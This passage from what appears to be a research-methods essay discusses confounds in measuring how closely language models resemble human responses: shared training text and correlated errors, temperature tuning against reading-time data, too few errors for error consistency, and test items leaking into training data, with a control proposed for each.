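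Linguists have the same problem, because related languages share features by descent. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model that separates the part of each feature shared by a language family from the part specific to each language, then estimates the correlation between features at both levels. In its example, there was a clear correlation across families, but it was unclear whether one existed within them. A study of language models with only a few members per family could easily be just as inconclusive about correlations within families.

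### Shared training text

Training text could also make resemblance and agreement correlate, since models trained on more lists and answers written by people could score higher on both.

One sign that models are not independent of each other is that they agree on answers that people rarely give. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Choosing only highly capable models for the test may therefore make their answers less independent.

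Models from different companies may also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

The best way to check whether training text explains the link between resemblance and agreement is to compare models trained on the same text, such as the Pythia models. If the link appears across model families but disappears among these models, the text is the more likely explanation. If the link remains, the text can't explain it, although differences in model size still might.

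### Tuning the temperature to fit

Choosing each model's temperature to maximise its match to people may create a resemblance that the model doesn't otherwise have. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on three sets of reading times. A temperature of about 2.5 gave the best fit, which was 14% to 89% better than the fit at the usual setting of 1.

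Changing the temperature can scale two words' surprisals by different factors, even if they start out equal. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.8, or a surprisal of 0.32 bits. Four alternatives to the first word share the remaining probability equally, while the second word has a single alternative with all of it. At a temperature of 2, the first word's surprisal rises to 1 bit and the second's to 0.58.

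Most of the improvement came from words that GPT-2 splits into several pieces. The surprisal of such a word is the sum over its pieces, so a higher temperature can raise it once for each piece. This effect depends on how the model divides up text, so the improvement is poor evidence that the model predicts words as readers do. The higher temperature also made the model's probabilities much less accurate as predictions of the text.

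A sign of this error is a link that appears only when each model runs at its own best temperature. The researcher should set the temperature without using the agreement data and then repeat the analysis at other settings. In a check of this kind, most of the findings in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) held at a temperature of 0, but Centaur became much more repetitive. Paris-Colombo and colleagues also recommend checking any chosen setting against several measures.

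### Too few errors

If the test uses easy questions with right answers, people and models will make few mistakes to compare. Error consistency then becomes unstable and, as Klein and colleagues found in simulations with few trials, tends to be too low. Signs of this instability include a wide confidence interval or a ranking of models that changes when the researcher resamples the questions.

Klein and colleagues generally recommend accuracy of around 75%, but they point out that the score is easiest to interpret when people answer exactly half the questions correctly. Agreement expected by chance is then 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, so the score equals the rate of copying even when the model's accuracy differs from people's.

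Obvious answers cause a similar problem in open-ended lists. If nearly everyone names an umbrella as protection for a camera, any model that also names it will overlap more with the human answers, but that reveals little. The researcher can remove the most common answer in each category and check whether the models' ranking stays roughly the same.

### Test items already in the training data

If a model learned people's answers to a category from a published study, that category is not novel to it. Such a model will probably agree with people much more on published categories than on new ones that people find equally difficult. Models trained after the answers appeared online should also do better on the published categories than similar models trained before, but no better on the new ones.

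The researcher should write new categories after the models' training ended, and keep the human answers private until the models have been tested. If a model's training text is public, the researcher can search it for the category or something close to it. The researcher can also change the details of a published category. In the camera example, the question could become what would keep the rain off a cello. A bag that fits a camera won't fit a cello, so a model that repeats a memorised list will give some answers that people would not. Paris-Colombo and colleagues cite work by Schröder and colleagues in which even Centaur failed to follow people's responses when rewording changed the meaning of the items.
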